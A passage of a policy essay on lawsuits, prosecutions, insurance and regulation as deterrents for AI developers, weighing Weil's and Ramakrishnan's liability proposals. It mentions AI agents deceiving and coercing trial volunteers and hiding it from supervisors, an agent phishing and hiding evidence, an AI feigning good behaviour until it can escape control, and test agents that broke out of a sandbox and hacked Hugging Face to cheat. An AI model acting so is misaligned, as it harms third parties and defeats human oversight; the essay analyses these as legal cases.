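# Post-hoc accountability as a deterrent for developers and deployers of AI

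## How punishment after the fact is meant to deter

Post-hoc accountability is the set of legal, official or public consequences that an organisation may face after it has acted, usually after someone has been harmed. These include lawsuits, prosecutions, tribunals and official investigations. Regulation in advance consists of rules, licences, audits and inspections that apply before any harm occurs. Both apply to AI developers, which train models and decide how to release them, and to deployers, which use AI systems in their own services or work. Much of what these companies do happens out of officials' sight, and in those cases the law can restrain a company only through what it expects to happen later.

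One such decision, at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, became public in 2024. The year before, the company had voluntarily promised the White House that it would rigorously test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. According to a Washington Post report that the Sun Journal reprinted, OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date for the model GPT-4o, and testers then squeezed the safety evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", and a member of its testing team said that a week was enough. If the tests turned up anything alarming, the plan was to launch an earlier version that had already been through testing, though employees expected the new model to pass. This was not a clear case of recklessness, but no regulator had to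 approve the launch, and nobody outside the company could require more testing.

The pressure continued in 2025. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on OpenAI notes that the company launched its Deep Research tool in February before publishing the tool's safety report, and that in April, according to the Financial Times, it substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing.

A company's basic choice is whether to launch now and earn more, or test longer and perhaps find a fault. If it launches now and something goes wrong, it may be held accountable in any of four ways.

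### The four routes

Almost anyone who can claim an injury can bring a civil suit, including a user, a bereaved family, another company or a government. British Columbia, for example, sued OpenAI in California over a mass shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The court can award compensation and sometimes punitive damages, which are additional money meant to punish or deter. It can also order the defendant to take or stop a particular action. In common-law countries, the plaintiff generally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. Daily Citizen's *AI Company Rushed Safety Testing, Contributed to Teen's Death, Parents Allege* describes a suit by parents who blame GPT-4o for their son's death. They allege that testers asked the model one harmful question and moved on, so OpenAI did not know how it would behave in long conversations.

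Regulators and US state attorneys general (each state's chief legal officer) can act without waiting for a victim to sue, and they can demand documents before deciding whether to bring a case. In June 2026 a coalition of attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena on subjects from advertising to the handling of health data, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026). *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) put the number of attorneys general at 42. Depending on the statute, such officials can usually win a civil penalty, a court order or both. A court order can be more severe than a penalty. In September 2026, for example, Florida's attorney general asked a judge to halt OpenAI's development of new models until more safety measures were in place (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks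 judge to halt new OpenAI model development*).

A company may also be penalized for breaking a rule even if no one was injured. A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law, SB 53, by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) said the allegation could expose the company to millions of dollars in fines. Only the state, not the watchdog group, could seek the fines. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

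Criminal cases normally need a public prosecutor, who has to meet a much higher standard of proof than a civil plaintiff. If the prosecution succeeds, the court can fine the company, convict its executives and send them to prison. In France, investigating judges can take charge of the inquiry, as Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) describes. The prosecutor asked them to place Musk and several companies, including the AI developer xAI, under formal investigation, partly over sexual deepfakes made with xAI's chatbot Grok. Musk had earlier called the investigation "politically motivated". In Florida, the attorney general's investigation of OpenAI expanded to include possible criminal charges, according to Rohrer's *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026). He also wants new criminal penalties for companies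 whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to News Service of Florida's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026), which suggests some doubt that current law reaches far enough. International criminal tribunals can also impose criminal punishment, but they try individuals, for crimes such as genocide, and punish mainly by imprisonment.

The last route, an official investigation with published findings, may end with no penalty. A privacy commissioner, an accident board or a legislature can open one, sometimes after a complaint from the public. In May 2026, four Canadian privacy regulators announced that the initial development of ChatGPT had not complied with federal and provincial privacy law. The investigation produced findings and recommendations, according to OIPC of Alberta's *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into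 OpenAI results in joint report* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *News Canada OpenAI Privacy Investigation 2026* (2026) quotes Canada's federal commissioner as saying that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT "without having fully addressed known privacy issues", which amounts to releasing it too early. The federal office had announced its investigation on 4 April 2023, according to the Ontario Bar Association, so the findings came a little over three years later. They concerned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex three months before they were announced.

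### The expected sanction

How much should a company fear all this on the day it decides? The usual model comes from the economist Gary Becker. In Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, a person commits an offence if the utility (roughly, the satisfaction) to be expected from it exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in other uses. Becker meant this to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery. If the offence brings a gain Y, the probability of conviction is p, and the punishment is worth f in money, then the expected utility is

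p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U turns money into utility. For an offender who is risk neutral, meaning one who cares about the average outcome and not about the spread, this comes down to Y − pf. The offence pays when the gain is larger than the probability times the punishment.

Becker's formula leaves out time. Davis (1988), in *Time and Punishment*, argued that an economic analysis of crime has to take account of when the reward and the punishment arrive. *Efficient Time Bars* (2002), a paper on why the law sets time limits for prosecution, starts from the premise that potential criminals discount the future more heavily than society does, and concludes that punishment after a long lag has only a nominal deterrent effect. Putting the delay in, a threat deters when

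G < p × S / (1 + r)^t

where G is the gain from the conduct, S the sanction, t the delay in years and r the yearly rate at which the decision-maker discounts future money.

Suppose an early launch is worth $100 million more to the company than a launch after further testing. There is a 0.3 chance that the company will be held accountable for launching early, in which case it would pay $1 billion in five years. Before discounting, the expected penalty is $300 million, three times the gain, so the early launch looks like a bad bet.

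A company that discounts future losses at 10% a year divides an expected penalty of $300 million five years away by 1.1^5, or about 1.61, which leaves $186 million. That is well above the $100 million it would gain by launching now, so it waits and tests. For a company that discounts at 25% a year, the divisor is about 3.05 and the expected penalty falls to $98 million, so it launches. The two companies face the same law, court and odds, and they decide differently only because the second cares less about money it may lose in five years. The decision changes at a discount rate of about 24.6%. A start-up that may not survive without a quick success could plausibly use a rate that high, and so could an executive who expects to have left by the time the penalty is due. Whether real people discount penalties at a constant rate is a question for experiments.

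### Certainty, severity and swiftness

Since its founders, Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham, deterrence theory has described the threat of punishment in terms of certainty, severity and swiftness. In *Deterrence*, a review of the research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin defines certainty as the probability of a legal sanction given the offence, severity as how onerous the sanction is, and swiftness, or immediacy, as the time between offence and sanction. He points out that someone facing prison may rationally want to get it over with, but that it is always better to put off a fine. Companies' penalties are mostly financial, so delay works in their favour.

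In the formula, doubling either the certainty or the severity of punishment doubles the threat. Becker concluded that the cheapest policy against risk-neutral offenders is to catch very few and impose enormous fines on them, because detection is expensive and a larger fine costs the state almost nothing. One problem with applying this to companies is that a court cannot collect more than a defendant has. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it could not pay the damages a court would award, and the part it could not pay does not deter it.

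General deterrence is the effect of a threatened punishment on everyone who might offend, such as developers who read about a verdict against a rival. Specific deterrence is the effect of a sanction on the later conduct of whoever received it. A punishment can deter others without deterring its recipient. Nagin and two co-authors reviewed studies of prisoners and found that prison, compared with sanctions outside prison, has no effect on reoffending or slightly increases it.

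The size of the threat also depends on the legal standard. Under negligence, a company is liable only for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it is liable even if it took reasonable care. Suppose the further testing would cut the chance of a harm that leads to a $1 billion award from 0.3 to 0.1. If courts judge care correctly, a company that does the testing owes nothing under negligence, so skipping the tests adds $300 million to its expected liability. Under strict liability, the company would still face an expected $100 million after testing, so skipping the tests adds only $200 million, or about $124 million discounted at 10% over five years.

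Negligence seems to deter more than strict liability if the probability of being held liable is the same under both, but in practice the standard changes that probability. Under negligence, a plaintiff has to prove what the company should have done and did not do, and the company holds most of the evidence. Strict liability removes the need for that proof. Which standard deters more therefore depends a good deal on how hard carelessness is to prove.

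### What the research on certainty covers

Nagin's main finding is that the certainty of getting caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment does. Harsher punishment has a poor record. Young people in Florida did not measurably cut back on crime at 18, when they became liable to the much harsher adult courts. Longer sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. California's "three strikes" law did better, with arrest rates about 20% lower among people who had two strikes, but the cost of imprisoning third-time offenders for 25 years or more probably far exceeded the benefit. By contrast, when police in one randomised experiment roughly doubled their patrols at high-crime places, calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. The imminent threat of even a short time in jail was also a powerful incentive to pay overdue fines.

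These newer studies deserve more trust than the old ones. Durlauf and Nagin (2009) explain in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment* that early researchers measured the certainty of punishment by dividing prison admissions by the number of crimes, then compared the result with the crime rate. An error in counting crimes pushes those two figures in opposite directions, so counting errors alone could create the appearance of deterrence.

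The formula treats certainty and severity alike, so it cannot explain why certainty deters more. Becker's explanation was that offenders must, on balance, like risk. Nagin's is that an arrest itself brings shame and the loss of social and economic standing, whatever the sentence. An investigation may similarly harm a company before any penalty. The attorneys general began investigating OpenAI days after it had filed confidentially to go public, when even an unproven suspicion could be expensive.

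Still, most of this evidence concerns street crime, and it does not carry over easily to corporate decisions. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply, while crimes like fraud were less affected. Nagin also thinks that police deter mainly as "sentinels", by being visibly present before a crime happens, and that better investigation afterwards probably adds little to the risk of getting caught. Applied to AI, this view supports the use of inspectors more than lawsuits.

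Burglary and AI harm also differ in what makes punishment uncertain. A burglar hopes not to be identified, but the maker of a chatbot that does harm is usually known, and the doubt is whether anyone can prove fault. Nagin says the evidence that certainty deters pertains almost exclusively to apprehension. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of his work from the research arm of the US Department of Justice, adds that there is no evidence of stronger deterrence when conviction becomes more likely. The finding therefore gives only weak support to the idea that surer verdicts would restrain AI companies, and the case for that idea rests mainly on the model.

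### Why records matter to the threat

In the model, certainty is the product of the probabilities of each stage. The 0.3 in the example could come from a 0.8 chance that harm occurs and comes to light, a 0.75 chance that somebody with the power to act brings a case, and a 0.5 chance that the case succeeds.

Records most directly affect the last of these. Suppose the company's files show which tests it ran, what they found, who objected and who approved the launch. If this raises the chance of proving a good case from 0.5 to 0.75, the overall probability rises to 0.45. Even at the 25% discount rate, the threat is now worth about $147 million, and the impatient company, which would have launched, has reason to wait, even though fines are no higher and courts are no faster. If instead the company keeps so few records that the chance of proof drops to 0.2, the overall probability falls to 0.12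 and the threat at the 10% rate is worth about $75 million, so the patient company launches too.

Becker touched on the same point when he observed that cash has an advantage over cheques in illegal dealings because it leaves no record.

Under negligence, good records can also protect a company that tested properly, because it can use them to show that it did. This lowers its chance of losing and widens the gap between what careful and careless companies should expect to pay. But companies create and store most of this evidence themselves, and a company that expects to lose in court has a strong incentive to keep as little of it as possible, unless missing records carry a separate penalty.

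## The case for making liability the main check on AI developers

Some legal scholars would rely more on lawsuits than on regulators to keep AI developers careful. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who specialises in AI governance and tort law, the law under which people sue for injuries, makes the fullest case. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) responds to three writers who wanted lawsuits mainly to fill gaps until regulators had proper rules in place.

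Weil starts from the idea of a negative externality, a harm that one party causes and others bear. If a developer's model helps terrorists build a bioweapon, the developer keeps the revenue from the model while strangers suffer the attack. The textbook remedy is to make whoever causes the harm pay for it. A tax does this best for carbon dioxide, because the harm per ton is fairly well known and it is very hard to trace a particular injury to a particular emission. With AI, it is hard to say how much danger one company's decision adds, but when a system hurts someone, the victim can often find out whose system it was. Weil would therefore make companies pay for harm when it happens, and rely on them to anticipate that liability.

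Officials who write rules in advance must work out which safety measures are worth their cost, and they know less about frontier models than the companies that train them. A company that expects to pay for any harm its model causes has a reason to find the cheapest way to make it safer, including ways no official has thought of. Under a rulebook, it has little reason to do more than the rules require. Weil thinks this advantage matters especially for AI because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, so even an excellent regulator could not write the correct rules.

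Liability also does not require a legislature to agree first on how dangerous AI is, a question on which experts are far apart. Weil (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that liability scales with the injuries that actually occur, so companies pay little if the sceptics are right and a lot if the pessimists are. Bystanders gain most from liability. A user who dislikes a chatbot can switch to a rival's, but someone whose identity an AI agent steals was never a customer and cannot put pressure on the company by leaving.

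### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today, and Weil expects courts to apply it narrowly. When the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court considers whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth making or required such a heavy car. Weil thinks a court in an AI case would likewise check whether the developer had done the usual safety training and testing, but would not question the decision to release a system that nobody fully understands. Suppose OpenAI runs all the standard tests on a model and a criminal then gets around its safeguards to operate a huge internet scam. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil says the company would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

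Weil instead proposes strict liability, an old rule under which someone who blasts rock near a road or keeps a pet tiger has to pay for the resulting injuries however careful they were. American courts apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which must be uncommon and must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil considers training a frontier model plainly uncommon, since so few organisations have the computing power to do it, which leaves only the risk condition to argue over. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, also favours strict liability, arguing that the makers of AI admit they do not know what their technology can do.

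Weil also helped to design a narrower version, Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358. A user might tell an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent might do so by sending phishing emails, stealing identities and hiding the evidence. The user would have done nothing wrong, and the victims might be unable to name any precaution that the developer should have taken. The bill would still make the developer pay if the victims proved that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen it.

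Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School, one of the three writers Weil was answering, has since argued at length for negligence in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, fits AI. Courts have generally refused to apply it to people who sell dangerous things, such as guns, rather than use them. As more companies build models with dangerous abilities, it will also become harder to call the activity uncommon.

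Ramakrishnan's larger worry is that liability would discourage useful answers. A developer whose model answers a question about safe doses of a common medicine helps many people but earns only a fraction of what the help is worth. If the developer must pay whenever somebody uses the answer for self-harm, even if giving the answer was justified, it will make the model refuse far too often. Weil responds that governments can subsidise useful AI directly. Ramakrishnan replies, more convincingly, that a general subsidy does not change what a company stands to lose by answering a particular question. A subsidy targeted precisely enough to do so would be very hard to run.

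He also thinks Weil underrates negligence. Courts have accepted that simply releasing a product can be careless. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The companies all said that they had taken reasonable precautions. Their own promises may help to define what is reasonable. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that a company that publicly acknowledges catastrophic risks and commits to safety standards strengthens the case for holding it to those standards.

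When carelessness is hard to prove, Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer it from a model's behaviour if that behaviour is bad enough, such as a chatbot encouraging a user to commit suicide. That would bring negligence close to strict liability for clear malfunctions. The two scholars would still disagree about whether a careful developer should be liable when somebody else misuses a working model.

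### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

In the early-launch example above, the company could pay the $1 billion penalty it faced. A catastrophe could cost far more than any company has, and the threat of a lawsuit stops growing once damages exceed what the company can pay.

Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a developer whose assets are worth less than $1 trillion. It can release a powerful model with a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in property damage, or release it in a more profitable way with a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion. Say the company is worth $800 billion. The first option imposes an expected harm of $10 billion on other people, and the second imposes $50 billion. But the company would lose everything in either disaster, so under strict liability each option costs it an expected $8 billion. The additional $40 billion of expected harm costs the company nothing, so it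 will choose the more dangerous release even if the extra profit is small.

Weil accepts this. He adds that some disasters would leave no working courts, and that after human extinction there would be nobody to sue.

How close AI companies are to being unable to pay for a disaster depends on its size. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considered a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay it. It would plausibly have bankrupted many of the start-ups, though Trout thought that OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to raise the money from investors. Trout put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion, and investors have since valued it at several times that.

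A leading developer could therefore probably survive a $20 billion judgment today, but it might not survive a multi-trillion-dollar one. A court cannot collect a company's market value, and much of that value would vanish after a disaster of that size. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, concluded that other problems distort developers' choices more than their limited assets do. These problems include the race for market share, overconfident founders, and the fact that one company's safety research also benefits its rivals.

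### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes collecting damages before a catastrophe, when a smaller accident reveals the same danger, because nobody could collect them afterward. Courts would add punitive damages to the ordinary compensation for the accident, so that the company also pays for the disaster it risked.

His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. A jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Divided among the hundred victims, that gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

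The sum needs one more step. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, where Weil sets out his calculation, the goal is for companies to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. But the clinical-trial accident was not certain to happen. If it had a 1-in-5 chance, a company deciding whether to deploy the system would expect to pay only $400 million in punitive damages. To make it expect $2 billion, the award has to be $10 billion. In general,

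award = p × H / q

where p is the chance of the catastrophe, H is the harm it would do, and q is the chance of a smaller accident that leads to a successful lawsuit.

Suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but no company could pay $10 trillion in damages. If a smaller accident with the same cause has a 1-in-10 chance of happening, and courts would award $10 billion in punitive damages for it, the company faces an expected cost of $1 billion in advance, the same as if it could pay for the catastrophe.

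The same method fixes the problem in Ramakrishnan's example if warnings are common enough. Suppose each release also has a 1-in-2 chance of causing a smaller accident, with awards of $20 billion for the safer release and $100 billion for the more dangerous one. An $800 billion company could pay either award, which would restore the missing $40 billion difference in expected cost.

### Pricing a disaster that did not happen

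American law does not currently allow such awards. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could seldom prove in an AI case, and judges are wary of awards that are a high multiple of the compensation. In the clinical trial the multiple is 200. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his law review article, Weil also concedes that there is no precedent for basing the sum on harm that never occurred. He thinks that state courts could change these rules, but not for AI alone, so legislation is more likely. Legislation could also put the rule in place before the first accident, in time to affect companies' decisions. In the abstract of *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil mentions diverting part of the money to an AI safety fund, which would reduce the windfall to plaintiffs. Trout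 is doubtful about the awards, and warned in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that they might violate the constitutional right to due process.

Even if the law changed, a jury would have to estimate p. Weil argues that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury is better placed than a regulator to make it because the jury has seen how the system failed. Both points are fair, but a regulator can often choose a sensible precaution using a rough estimate, while a punitive award changes in proportion to the estimate. If the jury puts the chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the award rises from $10 billion to $100 billion. At 1 in 100,000, it falls to $1 billion. Experts on catastrophic AI risk disagree by at least that much.

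Random errors in setting these punitive damages would do limited harm to deterrence, because a company deciding in advance responds to the average award it expects. But a company cannot pay the very largest awards in full, so errors on the high side are cut off and the average it expects to pay is too low. Punitive damages also remove one of liability's original attractions, which was that courts could compensate people for injuries without any agreement on how dangerous AI is. To set these damages, courts must form a view on that danger.

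### Whether a warning comes first

Weil acknowledges in *Your AI Breaks It?* that much depends on warnings, meaning accidents whose damages can be paid. If there are 1,000 of these for every catastrophe, he writes, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum. If there are only 10, punitive damages probably cannot deter the most extreme risks. The $10 trillion illustration assumed the favourable ratio, with a 1 in 10 chance of a payable accident and a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. With 10 warnings per catastrophe, the award would have to be $1 trillion, which few companies, if any, could pay.

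The most dangerous systems may give the fewest warnings. Weil himself describes an AI that understands its situation and behaves well until it has a chance to escape human control. Companies could make warnings even rarer by preventing small accidents without reducing the large risk. Weil acknowledged this possibility in reply to a reader, and would have the damages formula give heavy weight to how closely the risk of small accidents tracks the large risk. If warnings prove rare, he would consider requiring official approval before release, as for new medicines.

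An event in July 2026 shows that warnings do sometimes come. In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) recounts how AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sealed environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as part of an effort to cheat on the test. An outside investigation found that about 700 agents took part. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". Instead of suing, Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage, which Slabe considers a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on others in the industry. So an accident can clearly reveal the danger without leading to an award. In the formula, q therefore has to include the chance that the victim sues. If only one victim in five sues, the award has to be five times as large as it would be if every victim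 did.

Some harms have no plausible plaintiff. In Weil's example, a company publishes a model that foreign laboratories learn from, which pressures another company to hurry, and that company's system then hurts someone. Nobody could successfully sue the first company. Liability is also less effective against governments, because the law often shields them from suits and their officials respond more to politics than to money. In *The Limits of Liability*, Weil (2024) therefore calls liability a weak tool if states take over the leading laboratories.

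### Negligence near insolvency

Ramakrishnan proposes a different remedy, negligence liability, for the company choosing between the $1 trillion and $5 trillion risks. Under strict liability, a disaster would bankrupt the company however careful it had been, whereas under negligence, care might save it. If a jury would find the company negligent for the more dangerous release but not for the safer one, choosing the safer one would spare the $800 billion company an expected loss of $8 billion. Ramakrishnan adds that the company's lawyers could then tell its leaders that good testing offers some protection from ruin, which they could not say under strict liability.

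In his second, more detailed example, a developer with $5 billion in assets might cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion and can choose among three safety programmes. The last column of the table below adds each programme's cost to the developer's expected loss under strict liability, which is the chance of catastrophe times $5 billion.

| Safety programme | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to others | Total expected cost to company |
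|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is easily the best value for society, but under strict liability the company stops at the basic one. If courts treat the advanced programme as reasonable care and excuse a company that adopts it, that programme costs the company $50 million in total, compared with $60 million for the basic one. A negligence rule therefore improves the company's choice.

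On Ramakrishnan's own figures, negligence gives the company too little incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, though he calls the incentive significant. The programme costs $200 million, and a company that does nothing expects to lose only $100 million. If courts required the comprehensive programme, the company would go back to the basic one and risk being held liable, so a more demanding standard would produce less care. Weil's punitive damages could in principle justify the expense, but only if near misses were common. A company with the basic programme causes $2 billion of expected harm and can pay at most $5 billion, so the smaller accident would need at least a 40% chance of happening.

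Weil also stresses that negligence law rewards companies for adopting established precautions but gives them little reason to invent better ones. But the two remedies are compatible. Weil would allow his punitive damages in ordinary negligence cases too, so a court could excuse careful companies while charging careless ones for the catastrophe they risked.

Ramakrishnan does not think negligence solves the problem. Once a developer has caused a disaster it cannot pay for, it may take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive the judgment. He suggests that legislatures consider making directors and officers personally liable for catastrophic harm if they had not hired independent investigators. He also warns that liability discourages companies from looking for dangers, and concludes that AI needs rules set in advance as well as liability.

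### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, in amounts that rise with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A company could release a model only if an insurer would cover it at an affordable price or the company's investors would put up the capital instead. The insurer would provide a second, more cautious judgment of the risk, which helps if the company's founders are too optimistic.

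Insurance also changes the timing. A lawsuit five years away may not worry an impatient company, but it has to pay the premium now.

Insurers cannot cover the largest risks, however. Trout's ceiling of about $20 billion is a five-hundredth of the $10 trillion catastrophe above. Existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which are among the disasters people fear from AI. Insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for part of the harm. Insurers counter this with deductibles, higher premiums for risky customers and inspections. The policy memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* predicts that they will find this difficult with AI. They have little data on past losses, so they may charge a careful laboratory and a reckless one the same premium.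 Thousands of businesses may also use the same model, so one fault could lead them all to claim at once.

Weil and Trout disagree about how to handle the part of catastrophic AI risk that nobody will insure. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout draws on nuclear power to propose that developers alone should be strictly liable for catastrophic AI accidents, up to a cap set well above what they could otherwise pay and backed by compulsory insurance. The cap is meant to make the risk insurable. For the uninsurable part, Trout (2024) would have the government cover developers in a compulsory scheme and charge them according to their risk. Weil objects that a cap makes sense for compensating victims but removes the incentive to prevent the very worst outcomes. He thinks a cap was tolerable for nuclear plants because engineers know how to make them safe.

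Another proposal, in Lawfare, would make the frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what any one of them could pay. This would give them a reason to monitor one another and to share safety tools (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). It would also raise the limit on how much damage they could pay for, though a large enough disaster would still bankrupt the whole industry.

In his later paper, Trout favours requiring developers to insure only against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer that they own jointly. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned. A broader requirement would mostly add cover for small accidents, where he sees less need for it.

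Strict liability could also make insurance more expensive for everyone. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability would duplicate a great deal of insurance coverage, and that potential victims could be worse off if the extra cost exceeded the benefit from greater safety.

The requirement also means that somebody has to decide, before any harm occurs, which capabilities are dangerous and how much cover each model needs. This is some of the work that liability was supposed to avoid, and Weil acknowledges that it makes his scheme partly a form of advance regulation.

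### Criminal liability

Darryl Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser in Australia, would add a criminal offence. He argues that a conviction publicly condemns what the company did, while damages only move money between two parties. A court could also order the company to withdraw a model, or put it on probation and supervise its reforms. A prosecutor can also act when the victim, like Hugging Face, prefers not to sue.

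Slabe's model is a 2023 British law that makes a large organisation guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it can prove that it had reasonable procedures to prevent this. For AI, the prosecution would have to show that a system caused harm above a set threshold and that the defendant developed and deployed it, even if only for internal use. The company would escape conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe describes this as essentially a negligence offence with the burden of proof on the company, which has the evidence.

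Slabe designed it this way because intent is hard to establish. When a human employee hacks a rival for the firm's benefit, an American court can treat the employee's guilty mind as the company's. English law generally requires a senior manager to have had the guilty mind. If an AI agent does the hacking on its own initiative, it may be that no human intended it, and the agent's own intention can't count because the agent is not a legal person. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would treat the AI as an employee and infer a guilty state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct. Slabe replies that such a pattern may be hard to prove, and that this approach would ignore how good the company's safeguards were.

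Slabe's offence avoids the question of intent, but a fine, like damages, can take no more from a company than it has. Prison sentences for executives would not have that limit. The US Supreme Court has upheld convictions of senior officers who neither committed nor knew of an offence, but it generally presumes that prosecutors must prove fault when the penalties are severe. A prosecutor who wanted a long sentence would probably need evidence of what a particular executive knew about the model before its release.

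## The case for rules and inspection before harm occurs

Weil's insurance requirement is already partly regulation. Economists have long asked how much further the law should go in that direction. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School listed four factors that should determine the choice between liability and regulation: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for the harm it did, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Shavell thought the law already broadly reflects these factors, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to lawsuits and regulating activities with serious hazards to health or the environment.

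### The four considerations applied to AI

Industry's greater knowledge of AI seems to favour liability, as Weil argues. Industry produced over 90% of notable frontier models in 2025, according to Stanford figures that Ramakrishnan cites, and most of the leading experts work there. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), the article to which Weil was replying, points out that technology may also change faster than an agency can update its rules, whereas a court can judge each case on its facts.

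The companies' advantage is much smaller for the gravest dangers, because nobody yet understands well how an AI system might evade human control or how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. The choice of legal approach should therefore depend on which one gets companies to investigate these dangers, and Ramakrishnan's main complaint about liability is that it discourages them from doing so.

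A large developer could compensate a bereaved family but not the victims of the worst catastrophes. Regulation has the advantage in those cases because an inspector can stop a dangerous release whatever the company is worth.

The chance of escaping a lawsuit varies just as much. When a chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide, the family can often find the conversation and knows who made the chatbot. But van der Merwe and colleagues observe that if a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose. Several companies may have contributed to the system, and if the losses are spread across many people in different places, suing may not be worth the trouble for any of them. Election interference may injure nobody in a way that a court recognises, and Weil agrees that liability cannot deal with such harm.

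Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation, because a regulator has to check companies whether or not anything goes wrong, while a court examines a company's conduct only after harm. Shavell (2012) used a simple model to show that this makes negligence cheaper to enforce than regulation, and that courts should therefore examine conduct in more detail than regulators do. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, a 1994 chapter from the US National Academies, favors lawsuits for very unlikely events, because writing and enforcing rules is slow and expensive. But it favors regulation when companies are too poor to pay for the harm they cause, and an AI catastrophe could be both very unlikely and too expensive for the company responsible to pay for. Cost is also a weak argument against inspecting frontier AI companies, because there are only a handful of them and inspecting them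 all would cost little compared with the harm at stake.

### Using both systems together

Shavell concluded in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that using both is generally best. Regulators lack information, so their rules fit some companies badly. Liability adjusts to each company's risk, but the company may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay.

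Take two developers, one with a dangerous model and one with a safer model. A regulator cannot tell which is which. Each developer can choose among three levels of testing:

| Testing | Cost of testing | Expected harm from dangerous model | Expected harm from safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $200 million | $40 million |
| Basic | $10 million | $100 million | $20 million |
| Full | $40 million | $20 million | $16 million |

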